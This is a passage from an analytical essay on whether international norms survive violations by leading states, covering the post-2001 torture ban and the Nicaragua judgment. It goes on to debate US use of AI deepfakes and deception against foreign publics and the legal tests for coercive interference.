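Mazanec's theory is about young norms, while McKeown's *Norm regress* (2007) asked whether a leading state could also damage an old one. The life cycle that Finnemore and Sikkink described ends when states take a norm for granted, and McKeown argued that scholars had neglected what can happen afterwards. He described senior officials in George W. Bush's administration as "norm revisionists" who presented torture as a necessary weapon in the war on terror. He argued that they succeeded at home, where many Americans came to accept torture. He thought most of the world still believed in the ban, but warned that further torture by liberal states might also cause a crisis in the international norm.

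In a 2009 article McKeown compared the officials' methods with those of the campaign against landmines. The campaigners had persuaded governments to treat a military question as a humanitarian one, and the officials did the reverse. If he is right, the skills used to build norms can also be used to dismantle them, and a powerful government has more resources to do this than a charity.

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who reviewed the article on the blog Duck of Minerva, objected that McKeown's evidence was largely the apathy of the American public, whereas the test of an international norm is how other countries react. She also suggested that the violator might lose its moral authority while the norm remained unharmed. But she agreed with him that openly claiming a norm no longer applies is different from breaking it and denying it. She wondered whether activists were wrong to press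 the Obama administration to clarify its policy on killing terrorism suspects, since a government that denies a practice may do the norm less harm than one that claims a right to it.

The argument that norms fail when leading states use the practices they prohibit would be weaker if young norms kept gaining support after such violations, or if a leading state gave up a useful practice to protect its standing. Mazanec briefly mentions a possible example. The Soviet Union was one of the main sponsors of the 1972 convention against biological weapons, but at the same time it started a huge secret programme to make them, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. Most states have still joined the convention, and no government now claims a right to biological weapons.

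The example has limits. The United States had already renounced its biological weapons in 1969, partly because they seemed to have little military use, which fits Mazanec's point about self-interest. The Soviet breach was also secret, so it could not easily set a precedent.

### Excuses that confirm the rule

The classic argument that a norm can survive breaches comes from the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. In the 1980s Nicaragua sued the United States there for arming the contra rebels and mining Nicaraguan ports. The Court could not apply the UN Charter directly, because the United States had excluded disputes under multilateral treaties when it accepted the Court's jurisdiction. The judges had to rely on customary law, so they had to explain how a rule drawn from state practice could forbid intervention when states intervened so often.

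In its 1986 judgment the Court held that practice need not be perfect, as long as states generally follow the rule and treat departures as breaches, not as signs of a new rule. If a state seems to break a rule but defends itself by appealing to an exception within that rule, the judges wrote, the significance of this is "to confirm rather than to weaken the rule", whether or not the defence is valid.

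In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice considered how Washington had justified its support for rebels in Nicaragua. American officials had given political reasons for opposing Nicaragua's government, including its ideology and its armaments, but their legal argument relied only on collective self-defence, a recognised exception to the ban on force. They did not claim a new right to support rebels whose cause they liked. The Court rejected the American defence and found that the rule against intervention was intact. It added that if a state did claim a new right, and other states agreed in principle, the law could begin to change.

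People often extend this reasoning to governments that deny the facts, but the Court's passage covers only governments that justify their conduct. The extension is somewhat plausible, since a government that hides its conduct presumably expects others to object. But denial is weaker evidence than a legal excuse, because a government might deny an operation only to protect its agents or avoid retaliation, without thinking it did anything wrong.

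The Court was also deciding what the law was, not predicting how states would behave. It held that declarations of support do not make a customary rule unless practice backs them up. A norm would fail this test if the most important states that endorsed it routinely broke it, however good their excuses were.

### Disputing a case and disputing the rule

In *Things we lost in the fire*, which began as a working paper in 2013, the political scientists Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann distinguished two kinds of contestation, or open dispute over a norm. In applicatory contestation, a government accepts the norm but disputes whether it covers a particular case or what it requires there. In validity contestation, a government disputes whether the norm should govern such cases at all. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argued that validity contestation tends to weaken a norm over time, whereas applicatory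 contestation leaves the norm itself unquestioned.

A government using AI for deception might say that its fake personas targeted only enemy soldiers in wartime, so a rule protecting foreign publics did not apply. That would be applicatory contestation, whereas claiming that every state is entitled to deceive foreign publics would contest the rule's validity.

Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023), in *International Norm Disputes*, compared six norms, including the bans on torture and commercial whaling and the historical disputes over privateering and the slave trade. They found that norms probably weaken when challengers attack their core claims, and stay robust when the dispute is about application and does not become permanent. In the two historical cases, the challengers' relative power also mattered, so the wording of a state's excuse may not outweigh its power.

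A dispute over how a norm applies can become a dispute over whether the norm is valid. Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff (2024) traced how this happened with the duty to prosecute the worst international crimes, which the International Criminal Court enforces, in *Contestation from within*. After the court's prosecutor sought the arrest of Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, the African Union asked the UN Security Council to suspend the case for the sake of peace talks. The Council only took note of the request, and it refused a similar one over Kenya. Some African governments then moved from disputing particular cases to calling the court colonial. The African Union told its members not to cooperate with the court, and al-Bashir made more than 75 trips abroad after his indictment. In 2016 the Union called on its members to withdraw from the court, and Burundi left the following year.

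Lesch and colleagues contrast this with how the United States dealt with the Committee against Torture, the expert body that reviews every party to the UN torture convention. American officials defended their interrogation policies before the committee in 2006, and the committee rejected their arguments. The United States kept taking part in the committee's procedure, its challenge to the norm had nearly disappeared by 2008, and few other states copied it. Lesch and colleagues attribute this partly to the committee's even-handed procedure, but acknowledge that opposition within the United States and from its allies also mattered. If they are right, a rule on deception policed by the Security Council, where the United States, Russia and China have vetoes, would probably create the same resentment as the criminal court did.

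Stimmer's *The Politics of International Norms* treats these disputes as a regular feature of international politics, and powerful states sometimes win them. When the United States bombed Libya in 1986 in response to a terrorist attack in Berlin, it claimed self-defence, but the UN General Assembly condemned the bombing. After the attacks of September 2001, most governments accepted that the United States could invoke self-defence against Afghanistan for sheltering al-Qaeda. Other states had come to share Washington's fear, and the accepted meaning of self-defence widened, roughly as the Court had said a rule could change.

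The claim that norms survive breaches is easy to protect from evidence. If excuses and denials both confirm a norm, and silence shows a guilty conscience, then nothing a government does could count against the norm. People who hold this view need to accept conduct as a test. It would be evidence against the view if states copied breaches they had seen, protests died away, or governments stopped making excuses.

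### The torture ban after 2001

Schmidt and Sikkink (2019) ran this kind of test in *Breaking the Ban?*, which examines how violations by a leading state, the United States, affected one of the strongest norms, the ban on torture. Sikkink had helped devise the life cycle model of norms two decades earlier. The UN convention against torture allows no exceptions, even in war or emergency, and the United States had worked to make the ban more precise and easier to enforce.

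From late 2001 to early 2009 the CIA ran a programme of kidnapping, secret detention and torture that held at least 119 people. Forty foreign governments, plus Hong Kong, helped by seizing suspects, hosting secret prisons or torturing prisoners on America's behalf. Justice Department lawyers wrote memos that defined torture very narrowly and argued that the president could override the ban. In public, officials insisted that the United States did not torture.

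Schmidt and Sikkink think this was an attack on the ban itself, although it looked like an argument over how to apply it. The ban's core is that it has no exceptions, and a secret policy of making exceptions contradicted that. They call this "covert validity contestation". A government's public excuse is therefore not always a good guide to what it is doing to a norm.

They judged the damage by four measures of norm robustness: belief in the norm's legitimacy, other states' reactions to breaches, compliance, and the norm's place in laws and institutions.

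They found no general decline in belief in the norm against torture. No state left the UN convention or the two regional conventions against torture, and more than forty countries joined the UN one after 2000. Worryingly, ten of the newcomers refused to recognise certain powers of the Committee against Torture, and four rejected the convention's definition of torture where it conflicted with their own law, as the United States had done in 1994. But while few states had protested against such reservations before 2000, 26 did so afterwards. Qatar withdrew its reservations, possibly because of the protests.

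To study reactions, Schmidt and Sikkink used the 251,287 US diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks published in 2010 and 2011. The cables recorded what foreign officials told American diplomats in private, when they had less reason to perform for an audience. The collection contains nothing classified top secret and covers some countries and years much better than others, so Schmidt and Sikkink checked it against other sources.

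According to the cables, American allies objected early but to little effect. Dutch officials raised the prison at Guantanamo Bay in every bilateral discussion of human rights from at least August 2002 to August 2003, and by 2004 many European officials were so frustrated that they avoided the subject in formal meetings. Allies coordinated better after the photographs of abuse at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq and the leak of the legal memos. Some also took action. Worries about what would happen to prisoners helped delay a Dutch deployment to Afghanistan by nearly two and a half years. Finland delayed ratifying an extradition treaty, and Britain began requiring a request for every American intelligence flight that passed through.

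Other governments found the American example useful. A European official said in 2004 that Sudan had borrowed the American idea of "illegal combatants" to justify some of its actions. In 2006, after Gambian authorities arrested at least 28 people and tortured some of them, the speaker of the country's parliament told an American official that the world had changed since 9/11, and compared Gambian policy with Guantanamo.

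Schmidt and Sikkink measured compliance with a dataset that scores each country's use of torture every year from 0 to 2, based on reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department. The average level rose mainly in the 1980s, before the American programme existed, and was roughly flat after 2000. So the world's most powerful state broke the ban for years without a general increase in torture.

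Before 2001, the average scores of the forty active partners did not differ significantly from those of other countries, but afterwards they recorded more torture than the rest. Schmidt and Sikkink think it more likely that working with the United States gave these governments a green light to torture than that countries known to have helped the CIA came under closer scrutiny. The Council of Europe published its findings on European accomplices in 2007, but nearly all of the increase in recorded torture in 2006 and 2007 came from countries outside Europe, such as Algeria, Yemen and Malaysia. The scores of the democracies among the partners did not get worse.

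This is the study's most important result and also its least certain. Similar scores before 2001 suggest that Washington did not simply pick habitual torturers, but governments with growing insurgencies may have been both more eager to help the CIA and more likely to torture for their own reasons. Ethiopia, Kenya and Somalia, which Schmidt and Sikkink cite as examples, were all dealing with armed conflict in the region.

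Institutions, the last of the four measures, kept growing. Two states had issued standing invitations to the UN's human rights investigators by 1999, and 94 had by 2011. In 2009 an Italian court convicted 23 Americans in their absence for kidnapping a suspect in Milan, and from 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Macedonia, Poland and other states that had helped the CIA. No senior American official stood trial, and Schmidt and Sikkink think this weakened the norm in the United States and elsewhere.

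They conclude that the expectation of enforcement did the most to protect the ban. Irish officials worried that their government could be breaking the torture conventions if a plane carrying prisoners stopped at Shannon airport. Governments with reason to fear their own courts and voters resisted, while others were freer to join in. In *Contesting the international illegitimacy of torture* (2014), Keating similarly found little evidence that a core group of states had come round to the American position by the end of Bush's presidency.

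The wider crisis McKeown feared had therefore not happened by the time Schmidt and Sikkink wrote, although they accept his point that the norm weakened inside the United States. The Court's reasoning might suggest that the norm was unharmed, but it was damaged, most of all among the non-democracies that had taken part.

### The charge of hypocrisy

In a UN debate on human rights in 2007, Cuba, Syria, Iran, China and North Korea said that American abuses disqualified Washington from judging others. Schmidt and Sikkink note that none of them said the ban on torture was weakening. A government that accuses another of hypocrisy assumes a standard that the other has failed to meet, so governments that practised torture themselves were publicly affirming that it was wrong.

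Such accusations are an odd sort of support for a norm, since the accuser gives up nothing by making them, and they made American pressure on human rights less effective. When US legislators visited Damascus in December 2007, one threatened to send a letter protesting against the jailing of opposition figures. Syria's foreign minister suggested sending his own about Abu Ghraib, Guantanamo and America's "flying prisons". Sudan's president cited American conduct when he refused to let UN peacekeepers into Darfur.

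The torture ban could withstand this because it had other defenders, including European governments, courts and campaigners. A norm that is only starting to form depends much more on its promoters, and if they are also its best-known violators, the charge of hypocrisy may stop them from winning over the first group of states. Mazanec saw signs of this after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance. In late 2013 a Russian government source claimed that Washington had lost its moral authority in cyberspace and that support for Russia's own UN resolution was growing.

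Whether "you do it too" supports a norm also depends on whether people already accept the norm. People who say it about torture mean that both sides are doing wrong, but people who say it about covert influence can just as easily mean that everybody does it and nobody should complain. When Russia complains about deepfakes of its foreign minister while researchers trace deepfakes to Russian networks, its complaint might help establish a standard, or it might equally persuade other governments that the standard is only for use against opponents.

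### From an old ban to a new norm

The torture case is good evidence about how a norm survives but much weaker evidence about how one forms. When the United States broke the ban, treaties had prohibited torture for decades and many states had written the prohibition into their own law. A norm against deceiving foreign publics with AI has no agreed text. An ally that lent servers or contractors to an American campaign would risk embarrassment, but its officials would have little reason to fear conviction, the threat that did most to protect the torture ban.

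Excuses are also harder to interpret when a norm has no agreed text. The Court's reasoning concerns exceptions "contained within the rule itself", which presupposes that the rule exists. A government can dispute how a norm applies only if states roughly agree on its content. While a norm is still forming, a claim that it does not cover vaccine rumours, or posts aimed at a hostile country, helps shape the norm. Leading states could therefore use such claims to narrow it almost to nothing without rejecting it.

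The two cases differ less in secrecy than they seem to, because the CIA's programme was also secret. But photographs, leaked memos, flight records and eventually President Bush's acknowledgement exposed it, and several governments ordered the secret prisons on their territory to close after the press reported on them. The evidence behind most accusations of covert influence is much weaker.

An operation that nobody discovers at least sets no example, as with the Soviet biological weapons program. Influence operations are only partly secret. Governments widely assume that their rivals run them, which gives each an excuse to do the same, but they can rarely prove it well enough to persuade other states to join a protest.

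The finding about partners probably carries over best, because it does not depend on the age of the norm. If cooperation with the CIA taught security services that torture was acceptable, a joint deception campaign could teach a smaller state's services that fake personas are too, and leave them with the software. Theory offers little further guidance. Lesch and Zimmermann (2025), in *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations*, still describe competing explanations of why norms strengthen or weaken, and call for research into the conditions that produce turning points. The UN's cyber norms are a closer comparison than the torture ban, since they are young and voluntary and states mostly break them in secret, although they are at least written down.

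## Two views of what leading states should do

Russia, China and Iran will probably go on deceiving foreign publics whatever the United States does. Most people who write about American policy accept this but disagree about how to respond, and nearly all of the debate is American. Some want Washington to compete and expect that to lead to limits. Others want democracies to restrict their own use of AI deception first, even if no rival follows.

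### Learning limits from conduct

The theory behind competing comes from military hacking. In *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining*, Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018) argued that because networks keep rivals in constant contact, a state that waits for an attack leaves the initiative to whoever is already probing its systems. They concluded that the United States should practice "persistent engagement", which means continuously looking for rivals' weaknesses, disrupting their campaigns and fixing its own flaws. Cyber Command, the US military's hacking arm, adopted the idea in its strategy that year. Fischerkeller and Harknett would reserve deterrence for armed conflict, where they think it works.

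They thought negotiated norms had achieved little. They argued that Washington had reached agreement mostly with governments that already shared its views, through the G7 and G20, while the UN experts deadlocked in 2017. They also held that the 2015 promise by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal commercial secrets failed because a negotiated text was the wrong tool for this kind of rivalry. They overstate how far agreement was limited to like-minded governments, since Russia and China both belong to the G20 and both had experts in the UN group that agreed the eleven norms.

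Their alternative draws on Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy. In 1960 Schelling pointed out that enemies who distrust each other completely still share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants. They can therefore bargain tacitly, with each side behaving in a recognisable pattern from which the other can infer its limits. Neither has to sign anything or believe what the other says.

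Fischerkeller and Harknett think states already hack each other in this way, as part of what they call an "agreed competition" that stays short of war. They expect rivals to use repeated moves to gradually work out what each will tolerate where their interests overlap, and to keep trying to outmanoeuvre each other where their interests clash. Some tacit understandings might later become written agreements. Fischerkeller and Harknett developed the theory further with Emily Goldman in a 2022 book, *Cyber Persistence Theory*.

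In the same year, Fischerkeller (2022) argued in *A Cyber Persistence Way to Norms* that military operations should also enforce norms that others had written. He argued that persuasion, peer pressure and penalties such as sanctions had all failed to change the worst offenders' behaviour. His main example was Trickbot, then the world's largest botnet, or network of hijacked computers, which Cyber Command reportedly disrupted in 2020 to protect the US election. Two months later, its operators had built a new control system that was harder to attack. Fischerkeller took this as a reason to continue such operations for longer. A sceptic could reply that the operators had learned to protect themselves but not to accept limits on their behaviour.

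In a longer paper with the same title as the 2018 article, Fischerkeller (2018) acknowledged part of the difficulty, namely that the competition was still maturing and that states might disagree about which operations were acceptable.

The theory is harder to apply to influence operations because Schelling's bargaining works only if each side can see the other's restraint. If an intruder gets into a power grid without cutting the power, the victim may find and interpret the traces, but a government that decides not to fake a video of a foreign candidate leaves none. Contractors make the signals even harder to interpret, since a rival cannot tell whether a fake reflects government policy or a firm's own initiative.

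The limit that rivals supposedly share is also much looser for influence operations than for hacking. Hackers can cause damage comparable to an armed attack, so a tacit rule against going that far restrains them. But hardly any fake video would count as an act of war, so the same rule would permit nearly everything Storm-1516 has done.

Persistent engagement also doesn't require deception. Against Russian influence campaigns, it could mean taking down servers, exposing fake accounts and warning targets, so someone could accept the whole theory and still oppose deceiving the Russian public.

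### The case for cognitive warfare

The writers who most want the United States to do more in this field usually talk about cognitive warfare, a contest over how people perceive events, judge them and decide what to do. The term is broader than influence operations. Charles Cleveland, a retired US Army lieutenant general, and two co-authors write in Small Wars Journal's *Cognitive Warfare* that NATO's chief scientist treats psychological operations, strategic communication and hacking as means of waging it.

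Colonel John Wilcox, a US Army civil affairs officer, argues in *What Strategy Demands from Influence Practitioners* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that the United States is losing because it is too slow and too restrained. He opens with an imagined scene in which a deepfake of an allied commander committing a war crime has reached three million views, while an American operator has waited more than 72 hours for permission to publish a truthful exposé. Lawyers are reviewing the post on a timetable designed for air strikes, and riots will start before they approve it.

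Wilcox wants commanders to set boundaries in advance and let staff act freely within them, giving more weight to the risk of doing nothing than to the risk of an imperfect post. He says many delays come from officers who mistake old habits for legal requirements. He also cites an estimate that China spends ten times as much as the United States on cognitive warfare, but that figure depends heavily on what counts as cognitive warfare, a term the Pentagon has yet to define publicly.

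The American exposé in Wilcox's scene is entirely true, so the scene supports approving true statements faster but gives no reason to invent people. Wilcox goes further in proposing a "Shadow Force" of allies, sympathetic citizens, contractors and influencers, along with local networks he calls "pirates", to do unpleasant work that soldiers in uniform cannot. Schmidt and Sikkink found that recorded use of torture by the CIA's partners rose after they helped the agency, which is a warning about this proposal. A government that hands its unpleasant work to local partners gives up much of its control over what they learn from it.

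Some writers who use the same vocabulary want mostly defensive measures. Robert Green, an independent researcher, argues in *Cognitive Warfare Runs on Data* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that stolen personal data lets a foreign power tailor messages to individuals. He wants stronger encryption, tighter controls on bulk data transfers and better protection for children's data. He also favours studying how stories spread abroad, but would keep the legal barriers that protect Americans and would not copy adversaries' tactics at home.

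### What Washington has ordered

Wilcox cites three recent documents as proof that Washington has accepted his argument. He reports that the 2025 National Security Strategy lists "destructive propaganda" and "cultural subversion" among the main threats to the country. In his account, the 2026 National Defense Strategy calls for allies to take primary responsibility for security in their own regions and relies on deterring adversaries by convincing them that an attack would fail. He takes this to mean that the military must shape what adversaries and allies believe before any fighting starts.

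As Wilcox describes them, however, the first document treats foreign propaganda as something to defend against, the second concerns deterrence in general, and neither tells the military to deceive foreign publics. The conclusion that the United States needs more influence operations is his own inference, though it may be a fair one.

His third document is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. President Trump signed the fiscal year 2026 version on 18 December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. Cleveland and his co-authors say it directed the Pentagon to define cognitive warfare by 31 March 2026, relate it to existing doctrine, decide which organisations are responsible for it and assess the value of "narrative intelligence", meaning intelligence about the story an adversary is trying to build. They also write "the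 committee notes", a phrase more typical of a committee's report on a bill than of a statute. If the instruction comes from such a report, the Pentagon would normally follow it, but it would not be legally binding.

A Senate committee had complained that the Pentagon lacked "strategic clarity" on cognitive warfare, according to HSToday's *Pentagon Lags Behind China in Realizing Strategies for Cognitive Warfare*. Green wrote in September that the deadline had passed and there was still no public definition. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Is Cognitive Warfare Dead on Arrival?* suggested that overuse might already have doomed the concept.

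The bills for fiscal year 2027 continue in the same direction. The Senate version has a section calling for a report on emerging technology and cognitive warfare, according to the legislation tracker BillSponsor. In June 2026 Representative Kat Cammack of Florida offered a House amendment that would require a strategy for countering foreign influence in the "cognitive domain". By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). Congress has so far mostly asked for definitions, studies and plans, though it had already given the military authority to act abroad in an earlier law.

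### What US law leaves open

American law limits these operations mainly by protecting Americans. The National Security Act defines covert action as government activity meant to influence conditions abroad while hiding the American role. The president must approve each covert action in a written finding and inform the congressional intelligence committees. The act also forbids covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion, policies or media.

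The Pentagon can run a secret influence campaign without a presidential finding, although it still has to report to Congress. Section 1631 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2020 affirms that the military may conduct clandestine information operations abroad and classes them as traditional military activity, which the National Security Act exempts from its definition of covert action.

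These rules do not protect foreign audiences. The Pentagon's campaign against the Chinese vaccine targeted Filipinos, and no American statute protects their opinions. The rules also do not depend on whether a message is true or whether AI produced it.

The ban on influencing Americans also has a gap because it depends on intent. Officials do not breach it if Americans happen to see a fake meant for somebody else. That distinction was easier to maintain when propaganda travelled in leaflets and local newspapers. Today a video in Portuguese, with automatic subtitles, can reach viewers in Florida within minutes.

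In interviews for a 2024 study, two former officials disagreed about how the rules would apply to a deepfake. A retired US general thought a deepfake of a foreign leader would require the president's approval in a finding. A former White House lawyer thought the CIA alone could decide whether to use deepfakes if the president had already approved a finding for the wider operation.

### A code and a review for deepfakes

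Daniel Byman, the Georgetown scholar who had described to The Intercept the tension between honesty and deception in the US government, wrote the study with two colleagues. It grew out of *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023), which argued that democracies have a self-interested reason not to answer deepfake propaganda in kind. Their citizens are used to better information and need it to vote, the paper argued, so a polluted information environment hurts them more than it hurts citizens of an autocracy. Byman and colleagues would rule out using deepfakes to divide allies, polarise societies or undermine popular support for a government.

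They stopped short of a complete ban because they expected governments to ignore one. They noted that the United States reportedly used a vaccination programme in Pakistan as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden, which did lasting damage to public trust in vaccination there. They reasoned that a government willing to do that for an important target would probably use a deepfake too.

They therefore made two proposals. One was an international code of conduct on governments' use of deepfakes, perhaps under the UN. They said little about what it would contain, but thought even states already using deepfakes might accept limits on those that disrupt industry or health care. They named the 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime as an imperfect precedent. It is an odd model, since it commits governments to cooperate against criminals but does little to restrict their own operations.

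The other proposal was a domestic review, modelled on how the US government handles software flaws. An agency that finds a flaw unknown to the manufacturer can exploit it against an enemy or report it so that the manufacturer can fix it. *The Case for a Deepfake Equities Process* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes this process as far as outsiders know it. The agency notifies a secretariat, which alerts ten agencies within one business day. If they cannot agree, they vote, and the losing side can appeal to the National Security Council. Under the proposal, a similar body would weigh the military value of a deepfake against the damage to public trust.

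Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian (2024), in *Government Use of Deepfakes*, worked out the details for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They drew up five scenarios and discussed them with six people, among them retired generals, a former intelligence chief and a technology executive. From these conversations they derived seven things that officials should establish before using a deepfake:

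1. how likely it is to work, and whether an honest method would do as well;
2. who will see it;
3. whom it might harm, especially civilians;
4. whether it complies with international law;
5. whom it depicts, with the highest bar for national leaders;
6. what it is for;
7. how easily someone could trace it back.

Officials would start from a presumption against using deepfakes. A senior member of the National Security Council staff would chair a review group, which would include the Departments of Defense, Justice, State and the Treasury and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Someone from outside government with a security clearance would represent the public. At least at first, the president would have to approve every use.

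All six interviewees thought that governments should not use deepfakes to influence their own people. They were more permissive about using them on foreigners, and largely agreed that deepfakes were acceptable against an immediate threat, in retaliation for an adversary's deepfakes, or to teach people how convincing fakes can be. The sample is small, and most of the interviewees come from the security world. The exception for retaliation is also broad, because Moscow has already released deepfakes of Ukraine's president, and a government that allowed retaliation could find a justification at almost any time.

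### One operation under review

In 2023, Byman and colleagues described a hypothetical case set in early February 2022, as Russian troops mass on Ukraine's border. The US military proposes to release a fake video of Vladimir Putin. In it, he brags that he can make Russians believe that Nazis run Ukraine and that he hardly cares how many Russian soldiers die. The CSIS report includes a similar scenario without naming the countries.

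The military hopes that the video will turn Russians against the war. Other officials would doubt that one clip could do this when the state controls television. Some might argue for waiting until Russians had casualties to be angry about. Putin could also go on air the same day, deny everything and present the fake as proof of American hostility.

Officials would then ask whether the truth might work just as well. That February the US government tried it, announcing that Russia planned to film a staged attack as a pretext for war. Reporters immediately demanded proof. If anyone had caught the government faking a video of Putin that week, its true warning would have been much harder to believe.

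The proposal's likely audience also counts against it. The video can work only if many Russians see it, and in that case it will also reach Ukrainians, Europeans and Americans. The former White House lawyer advised that the government should not make a deepfake that will attract "lots of eyeballs".

*Should Democratic Governments Use Deepfakes?* (Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian, 2024) argues that the public usually finds out about a government's deepfake eventually. Fact-checkers may catch it at once, better detection tools may catch it years later, or an agency may leak the story to take credit. The reviewers would therefore need to assume that the operation will be discovered and ask whether it would still be worth doing.

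An American fake of Putin might have done the most damage after the invasion. When evidence emerged in spring 2022 of killings by Russian troops in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, Moscow called it staged. That denial would have been easier to believe if people had known that the United States had faked Putin. Scholars call this the liar's dividend, when the guilty can dismiss real evidence as fake because people know fakes are common.

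The group would also have to consider that Putin could respond with more deepfakes or with force. Since the video depicts a sitting president, only the US president could approve it. Byman and colleagues do not decide this case, but by their criteria the group should probably refuse.

A narrower version is harder to judge. American intelligence officers might plant a fake recording of a Russian general voicing disloyalty where only Putin and a few aides would see it. The recording would not mislead the public, and Byman and colleagues accept that a government might consider using it in a grave emergency. But Putin might respond by purging his officers or invading sooner, and casting suspicion on one general would probably not stop a war.

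The review suits a single, dramatic fake of a famous person. It is much less suited to the systems that the Special Operations Command wanted, which would write replies to thousands of strangers under invented names. A White House committee cannot weigh each reply. It could approve or reject a whole programme, but it would have to decide before anyone knew what the software would write, or to whom.

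### Unmatched restraint and precedent

Advocates of competition can object that rivals may benefit from a state's restraint without returning it. Fischerkeller quotes Barack Obama's doubt that public shaming would have much effect on Russia, and a government that is not moved by shaming is unlikely to copy a good example. Restraint is also hard to observe, and a rival has little reason to copy a policy it cannot see. Outsiders know the software-flaw review mainly from one document released in 2017, and a deepfake review would be at least as secret. Byman and colleagues partly anticipate this problem, since they want the government to publish its procedure even if individual decisions stay classified.

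The stronger argument from advocates of restraint is that a democracy should hold back even if no other state follows its example. If its own lies damage trust at home and discredit its true statements abroad, that harm occurs whatever Russia does. Russian deepfakes would then be a reason for better detection and faster truthful replies, but they would not reduce the harm that American deepfakes do to the United States.

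Advocates of self-restraint also raise an objection about precedent. Depp, in *In Cyberspace, Actions—Not Words—Define Norms*, agrees with Fischerkeller and Harknett that states make norms mainly by acting, but he expects worse results than they do. In his view, frequent and escalating hacking has already become the norm, and the American pursuit of superiority will encourage other states to seek it too. He cites the scholars Jason Healey and Robert Jervis, who described two decades of cyber aggression as "a ratchet, not a pendulum". He also points to armed drones. The United States developed legal justifications for them early, which helped shape how others used them. If a state justified deceiving foreign publics in a similar way, any other government could use the same justification.

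Depp does not think more negotiation would help and wants governments to change their own conduct first. He also notes that states can hold back from a tactic because it has worked poorly. Russia's attempts to shut down parts of Ukraine's infrastructure by hacking achieved little in the early months of the 2022 invasion, and he hoped that failure would discourage imitators. By the same reasoning, states might give up AI deception if it kept failing, whatever they thought of its ethics.

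Laura Brent, a former NATO cyber official, offers a compromise in *Geopolitics keeps overruling cyber norms, so what's the alternative?*. She accepts that states will keep hacking, and would have them negotiate rules that make it less dangerous, such as requiring thorough testing of tools or built-in limits on how far they can spread. She compares this to nuclear arms control, in which governments keep their weapons but agree to limit them. For AI deception, an equivalent might be a promise not to fake medical advice or military orders. This would be easier for a leading state to keep than a complete ban, because it would not have to give up influence operations.

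The two camps disagree less about defence. Wilcox wants faster truthful replies to foreign fakes, and the former White House lawyer in the CSIS study wanted the United States to get ahead of Russian deepfakes and use cyber tools to shut down the people spreading them. Neither proposal requires the United States to lie. The camps still disagree about whether it should also deceive foreign publics, and that question needs separate evidence from the case for speed.

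### What would decide it

Whether other states copy restraint matters most to people who want a norm. The case for going first would be strong if allies adopted an American rule and rivals later moderated their own conduct. If no state followed, a norm would look less likely, but Byman's argument about trust at home would still hold.

That argument depends on how much operations achieve and how much exposure harms the governments that run them. If AI deception regularly changed how foreigners vote or fight, and governments caught using it suffered little, the advocates of competition would have a good case on narrow national interest. If the gains were usually small and exposure damaged a government's credibility for years, holding back would be sensible even against an unrestrained rival. Both the gains and the harm probably vary by country. Exposure abroad may do less harm to an autocracy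 whose citizens already distrust its statements and whose newspapers cannot report its lies. The same operation could therefore be worthwhile for Moscow but not for Washington.

Supporters of the theory of tacit bargaining should be able to point to some kind of operation that rivals were able and willing to carry out but stopped after meeting resistance. An absence of attacks would not be enough, because states may never have wanted to carry them out. Similarly, advocates of written norms have to show that a government gave up something useful after signing, and that it did so because of the agreement.

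## What states have agreed about deceiving foreign publics

States have signed a fair number of agreements that bear on deceiving foreign publics, nearly all of them written without AI in mind. The binding rules forbid only a few kinds of deception. Voluntary UN texts go further, but the leading states have either not endorsed the strongest ones or accepted wording that commits no one to much.

### The coercion test

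The binding rule most relevant to influence operations is non-intervention, which under customary law prohibits coercive interference in another state's internal or external affairs. CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention*, a reference page from NATO's cyber defence centre, takes its definition from the International Court of Justice's 1986 Nicaragua judgment, which set two conditions. The interference must concern something the target state is entitled to decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy, and it must use coercion. Persuading another country's public is lawful, even if its government resents it.

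The Court's clearest examples of coercion involved violence, through military action or support for armed rebels, and lawyers disagree about what would make a video coercive. On a narrow reading, one state coerces another by forcing it to do something it otherwise would not. *Strengthening International Norms on Cyber Election Interference* also describes a wider reading, on which it is enough to deprive a state of control over its own affairs, for example by manipulating voter registers. The widest reading comes from *Study on International Norms for Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference (FIMI)* (Dias, 2023), commissioned by an EU programme with Canada. Dias, an international lawyer then at Oxford, thinks deception can itself be a means of coercion.

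Governments are also divided on whether disinformation can be coercive. *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Disinformation and International Law* (Benincasa, 2023) compares their published positions. Germany looked at the scale and effects of an operation. Poland and New Zealand accepted that a broadly targeted campaign could be coercive if it affected a sovereign function, and Britain thought that covert interference in elections sometimes could be. Canada and Finland did not think disinformation could be coercive, while the United States, Italy and the Netherlands were in between. Most governments have not published a view. The NATO centre's page lists twenty national positions, dated from 2019 to 2024.

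### Two fake videos

Suppose a foreign intelligence service releases a deepfake on the eve of an election. In one version, the head of the election commission announces that voting has moved from Tuesday to Wednesday. In the other, a supposed former student accuses a candidate of assault, much as in the Talarico video.

Both versions concern an election, which is a matter for the target state alone, so the question is whether they are coercive. There is a strong case that the false date is, because people who believe it turn up a day late and cannot vote, whatever they wanted to do. The fake also partly undoes the government's decision about when to hold the election. Wheatley, in *Cyber Operations Targeting Democracy*, quotes the State Department's legal adviser, who said in 2016 that a cyber operation interfering with another country's "ability to hold an election" would clearly violate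 the rule. Britain's attorney general took a similar view in 2018 of operations that alter election results.

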